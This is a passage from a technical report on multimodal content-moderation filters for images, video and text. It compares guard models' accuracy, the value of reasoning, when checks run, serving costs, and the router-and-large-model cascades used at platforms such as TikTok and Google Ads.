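|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, prompts | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.22 | no images | 0.75 |
| MM-SafetyBench, prompts | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.22 | no images | 0.60 |
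| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| XSTest, prompts | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| XSTest, replies | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard, replies | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Nemotron has a clear lead on images but is slightly behind Qwen3Guard on text, so an operator with only text to check would do better with Qwen3Guard. Across languages, the two are level on prompts (0.854 against 0.853), and Nemotron is ahead on replies (0.847 against 0.817).

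The lead on images may be smaller on real uploads. NVIDIA itself criticises VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench for relying on synthetic, often blurry pictures, and says 99% of the images in its own human-labelled training data are real photographs or text on a plain background.

Documents are Nemotron's main source of false alarms. It flagged 6.0% of the harmless items in DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5%. NVIDIA had added harmless documents and charts to the training data to prevent this. The company suggests that forms and scans resemble private information, which the model has learned to flag. Nemotron did better than Llama Guard 4 on exam questions with figures (3.0% against 6.1%), and both flagged 0.1% of school diagrams. A service where people upload invoices or application forms would have to fix this problem before using the model to block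 anything, since at this rate it would block 60 of every 1,000 harmless documents.

### Does reasoning earn its delay?

The case for reasoning is that a model can work through a policy clause by clause instead of reacting to the general look of a post. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to do this with 123,000 examples, each with a written analysis. Their 7-billion-parameter version beat the runner-up by 0.19 in average F1.

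Most of that lead probably comes from the training examples. The runner-up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a general-purpose model with no safety training of this kind. ResponseGuard was trained on the same examples with the analyses removed. It averaged an F1 of about 0.77 over prompts and replies, compared with 0.78 for the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, which writes over 200 tokens per verdict. ResponseGuard scored slightly higher on replies (0.773 against 0.766) and lower on prompts (0.759 against 0.787), mainly on those with images.

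Those two models differ in more than reasoning, so a fairer test trains one base model with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues did this and found that including the analyses helped. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no benefit on text for a model with about 1 billion parameters, which scored 0.8135 with reasoning and 0.8142 without.

Sreedhar and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile these results. They trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter text model and tested them on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies that were not in the training data.

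| Version | Average time per item, batched | F1, standard tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 19 ms | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Trained both ways, run without reasoning | about 19 ms | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 26 ms | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Full reasoning, about 300 tokens | 51 ms | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On the standard tests, the best version was trained on written analyses but did not write any when it ran. Reasoning can therefore improve a filter during training and then be turned off, so that it adds no wait in use. On custom policies, however, full reasoning raised F1 by 0.033, while a single sentence of reasoning gave less than a third of that gain. Most of the improvement came from policies that contradict ordinary safety rules, such as one that allows slurs in a game.

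Nemotron's results on custom policies are much less favourable to reasoning.

| Policy | Direct mode, F1 | Reasoning mode, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| No financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| No tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
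| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.85 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved results most with the game policy and worsened them most with the film policy, although both policies permit content that a standard filter would flag. The result may be weaker because NVIDIA shortened the analyses it trained Nemotron on. Short analyses also lost most of the benefit of reasoning in Sreedhar and colleagues' test. An operator can't assume that reasoning will help with its own policy, so it should test both modes on labelled examples.

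For general-purpose models, Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off when moderating by written rules, because both models they tested with reasoning became worse at naming overlapping violations. They suspect reasoning leads a model away from the literal wording of the rules. A more detailed prompt may improve accuracy while adding less delay. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short prompt, a detailed one, and a detailed one with instructions to reason in steps. On one set of disguised attacks, the F1 scores were 0.82, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively. Average latency across their attack tests was 1.0, 1.5 and 4.8 seconds. These are old models, and newer ones may use the extra time better.

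Reasoning can also make a filter miss more harmful items when an operator needs few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tuned an 8-billion-parameter text model and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless items. The model caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved accuracy at the default threshold.

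This happens because the analysis pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In one example, the model first gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% during the analysis. Raising the threshold can't remove a false alarm with a score that high. GuardReasoner-VL has the same weakness with images and text. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes recovers most of the strengths of each, but an operator still has to wait for the analysis.

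A written analysis could still help human reviewers and appeals, which is one of the uses NVIDIA proposes, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict. When GuardReasoner-VL wrote new analyses for the same items in the same study, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. This suggests that the verdict is mostly determined before the model starts writing, so a reviewer should treat the analysis as a pointer to what to look at.

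Direct mode is the better default for a fixed, familiar policy. Reasoning is worth testing on unusual policies and, as Cui and colleagues' results suggested, on content unlike the training data.

### When to run the check

How much of a check's latency the user notices depends on when the check runs. Suppose a chatbot takes half a second to begin its reply and then writes 50 tokens per second. Suppose also that the operator can use either of the two checks from the worked example, which take 90 ms and 1,590 ms.

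When the filter checks content before release, nobody sees the content until it passes, so the only harmful content that gets through is what the filter misses. On a social platform, a 90 ms check is hardly noticeable after an upload that took several seconds. Even the slower check may be acceptable if the platform shows a new post to its author immediately and to everyone else after the check.

A chatbot's reply is harder to hold back. A 400-token reply takes 8.5 seconds to finish, and the user would see nothing until then instead of seeing the first words after half a second. Nearly all of this wait is for the reply to finish, so a faster filter would barely shorten it.

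The filter can check the user's prompt while the main model starts on its reply. The 90 ms check finishes before the first word is ready, so it adds no wait. The 1,590 ms check delays the first word by 1.09 seconds. If the verdict is "unsafe", the operator discards the reply and loses only the computing time.

A check on the prompt, however fast, misses harmful replies to innocent prompts. If the system can also act, for example by sending emails or running code, the main model could do harm before the check finishes, so the operator would have to hold back its actions as well as its reply.

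To stop a harmful reply without withholding all of it, the filter has to judge incomplete text. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking after every token gives the earliest warning, but it needs one check per token and often means judging half a sentence. Checking the finished reply gives the filter the full context but comes too late to stop anything. *SentGuard* checks at the end of each sentence.

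Repeated checks are slow if each one starts from the beginning. For a 320-token reply checked every 32 tokens, the filter would process 1,760 tokens, more than five times the length of the reply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming, text-only filter that avoids this. It checks the prompt in parallel with the main model, then processes each output token once, as it arrives, and rates the reply up to that point as safe, controversial or unsafe. It raises a flag only after two consecutive tokens with a bad rating, so that one stray rating doesn't stop a reply.

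The streaming version scores about two points lower in F1 (out of 100) than the version that reads the complete text. In 813 replies where people had marked the first harmful sentence, the streaming version raised its first flag during that sentence 86% of the time. Even then, the user may already have read part of the sentence.

ResponseGuard, which also takes images, checks after each sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished and withheld 88% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which is too many for a usable chatbot. This is partly because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 3% false-positive rate per check and ten independent checks, 26% of harmless replies would trigger at least one false alarm. Real checks on the same reply are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but an operator still needs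 a stricter threshold for flagging text during streaming than for a single check.

Partial checks let users see whatever appears before the filter stops the reply. This matters little when the reply has only begun to describe something dangerous, but more when the first sentence is itself abusive. Showing the text after a short delay can reduce this exposure. Zhao and colleagues combined their streaming filter with a 40-token buffer and a procedure that goes back and rewrites the reply when the filter flags it. The share of safe replies, as judged by a larger model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The rewriting added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at the speed assumed here. Most of their test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would wait less.

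When the check runs **after release**, the user doesn't wait, but all harmful content stays up until the filter catches it and the platform removes it. OpenAI's moderation scores for streamed replies also arrive after release. The harm depends more on the audience and the queue than on the model's speed. A post that gets 20 views a minute will get about one view before even the slower check finishes, but about 200 if it first spends ten minutes in a backlog.

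Removing a post after it appears is reasonable for spam or mild insults, where a few extra views do little damage. It also gives a reasoning model time to recheck posts that a fast check has passed. But it works poorly for a threat aimed at one person. Anna will probably see the photograph of the knife as soon as her phone notifies her, and deleting it ten minutes later will not make her feel much safer.

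## What does it cost to check every item?

A small multimodal model can check 100 million images a day for roughly $4,000 to $30,000, or at most 0.03 cents per image. A frontier model costs $400,000 to $1 million for the same work. A longer policy, a written analysis or an inefficient server can each multiply these amounts.

### Two formulas

The operator of a hosted model pays the provider for tokens:

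cost = items × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

OpenAI calculates its charges this way, with a lower price for input it has recently processed. An operator that runs a model itself pays for accelerators, the processors (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic:

cost = items × accelerator-seconds per item × hourly price / 3,600

Suppose a platform checks 100 million captioned images a day. As in the latency example, each check uses 1,000 input tokens (256 for the image, 44 for the caption and 700 for the policy) and three output tokens for the verdict. The platform would then use 100 billion input tokens and 300 million output tokens a day. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its small model gpt-6-luna. At those prices, the platform would pay $10,000 a day for input and $150 for output.

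The table shows the daily cost of two small models and two frontier models at autumn 2026 list prices. The prices come from OpenAI and Google, except for Gemini 4 Argon's, which comes from Google Cloud. Gemini 4 Argon's price doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 700-token policy, short verdict | 5,000-token policy, short verdict | 700-token policy, 300-token analysis |
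|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $10,150 | $53,150 | $25,150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $30,750 | $159,750 | $105,750 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $406,000 | $2,126,000 | $1,006,000 |
| gpt-6-astra | $10 / $50 | $1,015,000 | $5,315,000 | $2,515,000 |

When the model returns only a short verdict, nearly all of the cost is for input, so a policy seven times as long makes the check about five times as expensive. Having the model write an analysis instead multiplies the cost by 2.5 at OpenAI's prices and by 3.4 for Flash-Lite, whose output tokens cost more than eight times as much as its input tokens. Google also bills a model's reasoning as output, so an operator that leaves reasoning on pays for it even if the answer is only "Yes".

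The least certain number in this example is the 256 tokens per image, which is Gemma 3's figure. Token counts per image vary among hosted models, and at 1,000 tokens per image the gpt-6-luna bill would rise from $10,150 to $17,590. Video would cost far more, about $161,000 for 100 million one-minute clips sampled once per second at 256 tokens per frame.

On the operator's own hardware, the short check in the latency example occupies an accelerator for 50 ms (15 for vision encoding, 25 for prefill and 10 for output). A hundred million checks a day take about 1,390 accelerator-hours, which requires 58 accelerators running continuously. At an illustrative price of $3 per accelerator-hour, they cost about $4,200 a day.

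Uploads don't arrive evenly, though. If the busiest hour brings twice the average traffic, the operator needs 116 accelerators to avoid a queue, and renting them around the clock costs about $8,400 a day. That is only slightly less than gpt-6-luna's $10,150, and the difference has to pay for the engineers who keep the system running. The hosted model is usually cheaper for a smaller service, because one accelerator costs $72 a day at this price however little it is used, and gpt-6-luna checks about 700,000 images for the same money.

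### Cheaper ways to run the same model

If the platform ran the checks with a 300-token analysis one at a time, each would occupy an accelerator for 1.55 seconds, and the platform would need about 1,800 accelerators instead of 58. Batching greatly reduces that number. In Sreedhar and colleagues' batched test, reasoning multiplied the time per item by only 2.7, and at that ratio the platform would need about 157 accelerators.

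Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a text model with 1.7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA B300. The processor generated 445 tokens per second with one user and 2,346 in total with 16. At $3 an hour, the cost of a million output tokens would fall from $1.87 to $0.36. Energy per token fell by about two-thirds, but each user's wait for each token rose from 2.15 ms to 6.35 ms.

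These measurements cover only decoding. A filter that answers in one word spends most of its time on prefill, which gains less from batching when inputs are long. Batching can still help a lot when inputs are short. In BELLS-O, large batches on a cheaper processor cut one guard model's cost by a factor of about 30.

Hosted models offer a similar trade between time and money. Google charges half price for requests in its batch service, which doesn't promise an immediate answer, and 80% extra for priority requests to Flash-Lite. A priority check with Flash-Lite therefore costs 3.6 times as much as the same check in a batch. The batch service suits rechecks of posts that are already public, but not a filter that holds each post until it has been checked.

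For a long policy, reusing the processed policy saves more than either of these. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, which is text at the start of a prompt that its servers have recently processed. Caching the 5,000-token policy cuts the gpt-6-luna bill from $53,150 to about $8,150, less than the short policy costs without caching. Filters such as ShieldGemma 2 and Nemotron don't get this saving because their templates put the image before the policy. An operator worried about the cost of a detailed policy should reorder the prompt before shortening the policy.

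An operator with its own hardware can also store the model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 8 gigabytes at 8 bits. Each decoding step then reads half as much weight data, and the freed memory can hold larger batches or a second copy of the model. Rounding the weights shifts the scores slightly, which can change the decisions on posts close to the threshold, so the operator should recheck its error rates afterwards.

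Better software lowers the cost without changing the model. OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 models had helped rewrite the low-level code they run on, which cut serving costs by 20% (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some of these savings reach customers. OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output from July 30, 2026 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*). The model accepts images as well as text, and OpenAI recommends it for cost-sensitive, high-volume work (*GPT-5.6 Luna*). Two months later its successor, gpt-6-luna, cost half as much or less.

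### Cheaper chips

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports that it halved the cost of its video checks by moving them to Inferentia2, a chip that Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes and rents to customers. Its engineers, led by Wangpeng An, describe the change in *ByteDance processes billions of daily videos using their multimodal video understanding models*, a guest post on the AWS site. As supplier and customer, both companies had reasons to present the move as a success.

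According to ByteDance, the system scans billions of videos a day and flags those that break the company's rules. It uses a "middle-sized" language model that ByteDance tuned for the task. The engineers reduced the model's weights from 16 to 8 bits, processed videos in fixed-size batches, and chose the largest batch size that let the model fit on one accelerator, so that each machine could run several copies.

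ByteDance compares the cost with that of "comparable" AWS machines, but doesn't name them or give the cost per video. It is also unclear whether the engineers tuned the model as carefully for those machines. If they didn't, part of the saving comes from lower-precision weights and better batching, which would have helped on any chip. ByteDance says the lower precision did not reduce accuracy, but gives no figures. The post is good evidence that a very large platform can run a multimodal model on every video, but weaker evidence that Inferentia2 costs half as much to run as its rivals.

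The saving is consistent with those Yu and Xiao reported earlier for the first version of the chip in *ByteDance saves up to 60% on inference costs while reducing latency*, also a guest post for AWS.

A more specialised chip could be much faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work at Exstill, a start-up that is designing a chip with one model architecture built into its circuits. Operators could still load new weights, for example to turn the same chip into a filter. The researchers estimate that their text guard would return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as on a B300. Exstill has not yet made the chip, so these numbers come from simulated circuits. The researchers also expect that careful tuning of the B300's software would roughly halve the speed advantage.

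### Models against human moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compares the cost and accuracy of six multimodal models with those of professional reviewers at brand safety, the task of keeping ads away from videos that advertisers don't want to appear beside. All the researchers work at Zefr, which sells this service.

The researchers collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, with 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol brands, for example, must avoid. About a third were in English and the rest in about eleven other languages. Reviewers watched at most the first minute of each video and judged 823 risky and 677 safe.

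The models received the same minute of video, along with the title, description, thumbnail and a transcript. Gemini models received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames from each change of shot. The researchers turned the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and counted a video as risky if the model answered yes to any question in the category.

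| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |

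Flash-Lite cost 1.8 cents per video, and human reviewers cost 65 cents. The small models were as accurate as their larger versions, so spending $394 more on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o did worst on death, injury and conflict, where it missed 36% of the risky videos. Every model was less accurate on videos in languages other than English, and all six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content.

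The comparison probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy relative to the models'. The researchers scored the models against the reviewers' labels, but scored the reviewers by having a senior colleague check a sample of their work. If a reviewer and a model disagreed about a borderline video, the disagreement would usually count against the model. The models are also old, and newer ones may come closer to the reviewers' accuracy.

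Llama had the highest total cost, although its cost per token was close to that of the small hosted models. Zefr ran it on a local machine and priced the whole running time at Google's rental rate for such hardware. Levi and colleagues suspect that the hosted models benefited from batching and caching, which their own setup lacked. An operator that downloads a free model and runs it in the simplest way could easily end up without them too.

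Images and video made up most of every model's cost. For GPT-4o they accounted for $381 of the $419, yet its overall F1 was 0.87 with or without them. Including them raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.86 to 0.91 overall and from 0.79 to 0.91 on death, injury and conflict. A platform could therefore save money by checking images and video only for the categories where they improve F1, and checking text alone for the rest.

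Even the cheap models cost more to run than necessary. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced about 62,000 tokens of one-word answers, which implies around 41 questions per video. The input counts suggest that the researchers sent the whole video again for each question. At Flash-Lite's 1.8 cents per video, checking 100 million videos this way would cost $1.8 million a day. Asking all the questions at once would cost around $45,000, but Dong and colleagues found that models often overlook violations when they have to name several. Caching the video and asking the questions separately avoids that problem and, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, would still save nearly 90%.

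Human review of the videos a model flags also adds to the cost. Flash-Lite's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe videos. At 65 cents per review, those false alarms alone would add about 11 cents for every safe video uploaded, six times the cost of the model's check. A more expensive model can therefore reduce the total cost if it raises fewer false alarms.

### Compared with the system it protects

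A chatbot operator can treat a filter as an added cost on every conversation. Anthropic has published this added cost for its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that check conversations with its model Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They multiplied average token counts from 1,000 real exchanges by Anthropic's list prices for Sonnet and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model from which they trained both classifiers. The inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and the replies only 607, so nearly all the added cost came from reading long inputs.

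The surcharge depends on the filter's price relative to that of the model it checks, so filtering is cheap for the operator of a frontier model but can be a major expense for the operator of a small one. Take these averages and suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-6 models. If a model checked its own conversations with one-token verdicts, the surcharge would be 89%. Written analyses of about 230 to 250 tokens each, the length Sharma and colleagues recorded, would raise it to 100%. If gpt-6-luna instead checked the conversations of gpt-6-astra, which costs a hundred times as much per token, the surcharge would be less than 1%.

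Anthropic reduced the added cost of its filter by redesigning it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of each version relative to the previous generation.

| Version | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt | 150% |
| A cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% |
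| A cascade that starts from Claude's own internal states | 3.5% |

Reading the reply together with the prompt made the filter harder to mislead but raised the cost by 50%, because a larger model had to read the replies. The first cascade then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier and better software accounted for more than half of that reduction, cutting the cost by a factor of three without any cascade.

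The last version first runs a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal states Claude already computes while writing a reply. The probe adds almost no computation and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new filters' overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier 23.7% is not directly comparable because it was relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a cheaper model. The 3.5% in the table is a better measure of the improvement because it compares the filters themselves.

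These overhead figures are mostly for text filters that look for one narrow kind of harm. A filter that covers more rules or reasons about each case can use much more compute. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. Adding an image to a 19,000-token conversation would barely change the percentage overhead, but no one has published a comparable figure for a service where most of the input is images. A social platform can't copy the step in Anthropic's system that uses the least compute, because no other model has already processed its users' uploads.

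## How do platforms avoid running the large model on everything?

A platform can put a filter that takes little compute, called the router, in front of the large model, so that only a few percent of uploads reach the large model. It can also group near-identical items, check one from each group and copy the verdict to the rest. These methods can cut the number of large-model checks by more than 95%. But harmful items that the router clears never reach the large model, and published tests rarely measure how many there are.

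### The arithmetic of a cascade

Every item in a cascade goes through the router, but only some go on to the large model. Compared with running the large model on everything, the cost per item is:

relative cost = (router cost + share passed on × large-model cost) / large-model cost

At the prices in the previous section, checking 100 million captioned images a day costs $10,150 with gpt-6-luna and $1,015,000 with gpt-6-astra. If gpt-6-luna acts as the router and sends 2.5% of the images to gpt-6-astra, the total is $10,150 + $25,375 = $35,525, or 3.5% of the cost of using gpt-6-astra alone.

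The router runs on every image, so its price limits the savings. Here it costs 1% as much as the large model, so the bill can't fall below 1% of the cost of running the large model on everything, however few images the router passes on. A router that costs a tenth as much as the large model can't save more than 90%. Cascades therefore help most when the second stage is very expensive or the router is almost free, like Anthropic's probe. OpenAI also runs small classifiers before a larger model.

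Recall multiplies:

total recall = router's recall × large model's recall on the items it receives

Of 1,000 harmful posts, a router with 90% recall sends 900 to the large model. If the large model catches 80% of those, it flags 720, so total recall is 72%, lower than either stage's own recall.

The large model's recall on the items it receives can differ from its recall on all content, because both stages may miss the same posts. Suppose the large model alone would catch 800 of 1,000 violating posts, and the router drops 100 of the 1,000. If the large model would have missed all 100, the cascade still catches 800. If it would have caught all 100, the cascade catches only 700. An operator has to label some of the dropped posts to find out which case is closer.

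A cascade usually raises fewer false alarms than the large model alone, because both stages have to flag a harmless post. It also changes the mix of posts the large model receives. If 1% of 10,000 posts are harmful and this router passes on 250, then 90 of those (36%) are harmful. The other 160 are harmless posts that resemble violations, so they are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

### Where to set the threshold

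A lower threshold for passing items to the larger model raises both recall and cost. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari et al., 2026) measured this trade-off on video. Its router gives each video one of seven labels, "safe" or one of six kinds of harm. If the router is at least 90% confident, its label is final. Otherwise, a 2-billion-parameter model writes an analysis and decides.

The router took 0.04 seconds per video and the reasoning stage took 5.02 seconds. The cascade averaged 1.76 seconds, which implies that about a third of the videos went to the reasoning stage. Its average accuracy over the seven labels was 76.7%, the same as when every video went through the reasoning stage, and higher than the 73.1% for the router alone.

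That average gives safe videos only one-seventh of the weight. The router alone wrongly flagged 12.4% of them, and adding the second stage raised this false-positive rate to 20.5%. On a platform where almost every upload is harmless, the router alone might be the better filter.

Passing on more videos did not always help either. When Nahin and colleagues raised the required confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 on a second set of videos, the average time increased from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds, but accuracy stayed between 82.0 and 82.9% and was highest at 0.6.

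A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may fail on another. *UCCI* (2026) recommends converting the router's score into a calibrated probability of error before setting a threshold. On 75,000 queries that involved extracting names and similar items from text, this cut costs by 31% compared with using the large model alone. Moderation cascades can save much more because most uploads are harmless and easy to clear.

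### TikTok's two stages

Wang and colleagues built the Filter-And-Refine cascade for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. Its router compares each new video with a bank of known bad videos, called seeds. An embedding model converts every video into a list of numbers, giving similar videos similar lists, and the router passes on any video whose list is close enough to a seed's.

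*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how TikTok chooses the seeds. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of similar videos and picks examples near their centres. The system also keeps seeds whose past matches were mostly real violations, and moderators add examples by hand when they notice a new trend. The system then monitors the matches and adjusts the seeds and thresholds.

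Moderators can add a seed to the router without labelled data, and in that sense Wang and colleagues are right that it needs none. But the embedding model that Liang and colleagues describe was trained on 430 million videos, including 230 million with detailed labels. The model used these labels to learn to group videos with the same kind of risk and separate those that merely look alike. The router is therefore quick to update but would be hard for a smaller company to build.

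The second stage uses LLaVA, an open design for multimodal models, with a 7-billion-parameter language model that gives its verdict in one token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples, divided equally among general questions about images, descriptions of videos and moderation decisions. The moderation examples follow the mix of videos that the router passes on, so they resemble the content the model classifies in use. Training took about 20 hours on eight processors, which would cost roughly $480 at $3 per processor-hour.

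The researchers tested the second stage on 50,000 videos labelled by people. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random violating video above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Best F1 (out of 100) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Older multimodal classifier | 36.81 | 65.3% |
| LLaVA, untuned | 31.32 | 58.6% |
| LLaVA, tuned to describe videos | 36.71 | 65.9% |
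| LLaVA, tuned on all three kinds of data | 61.29 | 87.7% |

F1 rose by 24.48 points over the older classifier, from 36.81 to 61.29, which Wang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 66.5%. The tuned model still makes many mistakes. If its precision and recall were equal, 39% of its flags would be wrong and it would miss 39% of the violations it received. Each F1 score is the highest that any threshold gave on the test videos, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do slightly worse.

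Part of the gain may come from the training mix, because the tuned model was trained on videos like those in the test and the researchers do not say whether the older classifier was. But the tuned model used only 2% as much human-labelled data, so the result is still strong evidence that a multimodal model can learn this task from relatively few labels.

In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the number of videos the system acted on rose by an average of 41%, with increases of 22 to 66% for individual kinds. Precision, the share of actions that were correct, also rose by 19%. If that is a relative gain and both figures have the same baseline, correct actions rose by about 68%.

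The cost figures are less consistent. The router removed 97.5% of traffic, so by the formula above the cascade should cost 2.5% as much as running the large model on everything, plus the cost of the router. Wang and colleagues report 1.5% and do not explain the difference. The videos passed to the large model may have been cheaper to process than average. The saving is large either way, but an operator whose passed-on videos cost an average amount to process would underestimate the bill by at least 40% if they budgeted from the 1.5% figure.

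A more serious problem is that all 50,000 test videos came from the router's output, so the test cannot measure how many violations the router missed. If the large model catches 60% of the violations it receives, the cascade catches 54% of all violations when the router passes on 90% of them, but only 30% when the router passes on half. The offline test would give the same F1 in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that the router may miss violations, but they do not estimate how many.

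When Liang and colleagues measured recall on three live trends, the similarity search found 96 to 100% of the videos, while the existing classifier found at most 2.1%. But the search already had seeds for these trends, and in a larger test on 25 trends the researchers used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds. The results show that the search is very good at finding more of what moderators have already found, but not how much harmful content resembles no seed.

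### Putting a multimodal model first

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has since built a cascade in which the larger model runs first, on every video. In *UNIVID* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model that writes a caption for each video, including anything that might break the rules. A small network combines the caption with on-screen text, the title and other risk signals, and sends suspicious videos to a model with about 1 billion parameters, which makes the decision.

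This is affordable because the captioning model costs only about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. It processes 5.7 videos per second on one H100 processor, so handling 100 million videos a day would take about 200 processors running continuously and cost about $18,000 a day. The system also replaced more than 1,000 models that each enforced a single policy, and other services, such as advertising, can reuse its output.

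In a simulated evaluation, the new system cut the share of views that went to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. It also made fewer wrongful interventions, with Yang and colleagues' "overkill rate" falling from 35.4% to 22.3%. These figures compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the better first stage. A separate test suggests that this stage helped a lot, because adding the captioning model's output raised the share of previously missed violations it caught from 33.3% to 59.8% at the same precision.

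A multimodal first stage can still miss violations. The model processes a sample of frames, so a brief violation may fall between them. Its captions also mentioned only 54.3% of the violating events in ByteDance's test videos, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.1%.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, rely even more heavily on written descriptions. Their system, developed at Meta, looks for advertisements that promise something the advertiser's website doesn't offer. A multimodal model summarises the advertisement and the website, and a lighter text-only model compares the summaries with the policy. Training rewards the multimodal model when its summary leads the text model to the right verdict, so it learns to include relevant details.

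The multimodal model still has to process every advertisement, but a platform could store the summary and check it against several policies. When a policy changes, the platform only has to retrain the text model. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a version with invented summaries of misleading advertisements in place of real examples. Its F1 score on misleading advertisements was within 0.2% of the score for the version trained on all the data. But the text model receives only the summary, so it can't use any detail the multimodal model leaves out.

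### Google's groups of similar ads

Advertisers often run the same picture many times with small changes. Google used this repetition to save on checks in a system that Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*. It enforced a rule against sexual content in image ads in four steps:

1. Select suspicious images, using their similarity to known violations, the advertiser's record and the scores of older models.
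2. Remove duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label, then choose a varied sample so that one image represents each group of similar ones.
3. Have a large multimodal model answer a question about each chosen image, such as whether it contains sexually suggestive content.
4. Copy the verdict to near-identical images, and use all the labelled images to find candidates for the next round.

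Of the 400 million images collected over 30 days, the system sent about 400,000 (0.1%) to the large model. Copying the verdicts doubled the number of ads labelled as violations, so most of the thousandfold reduction came from the first two steps.

The system labelled about twice as many images as an older multimodal classifier, with higher precision, so its recall must have been at least twice as high, though Qiao and colleagues do not report either recall figure. The system helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads would have received under this policy. That is a useful gain for a few hundred thousand checks, but the system is far from a complete filter.

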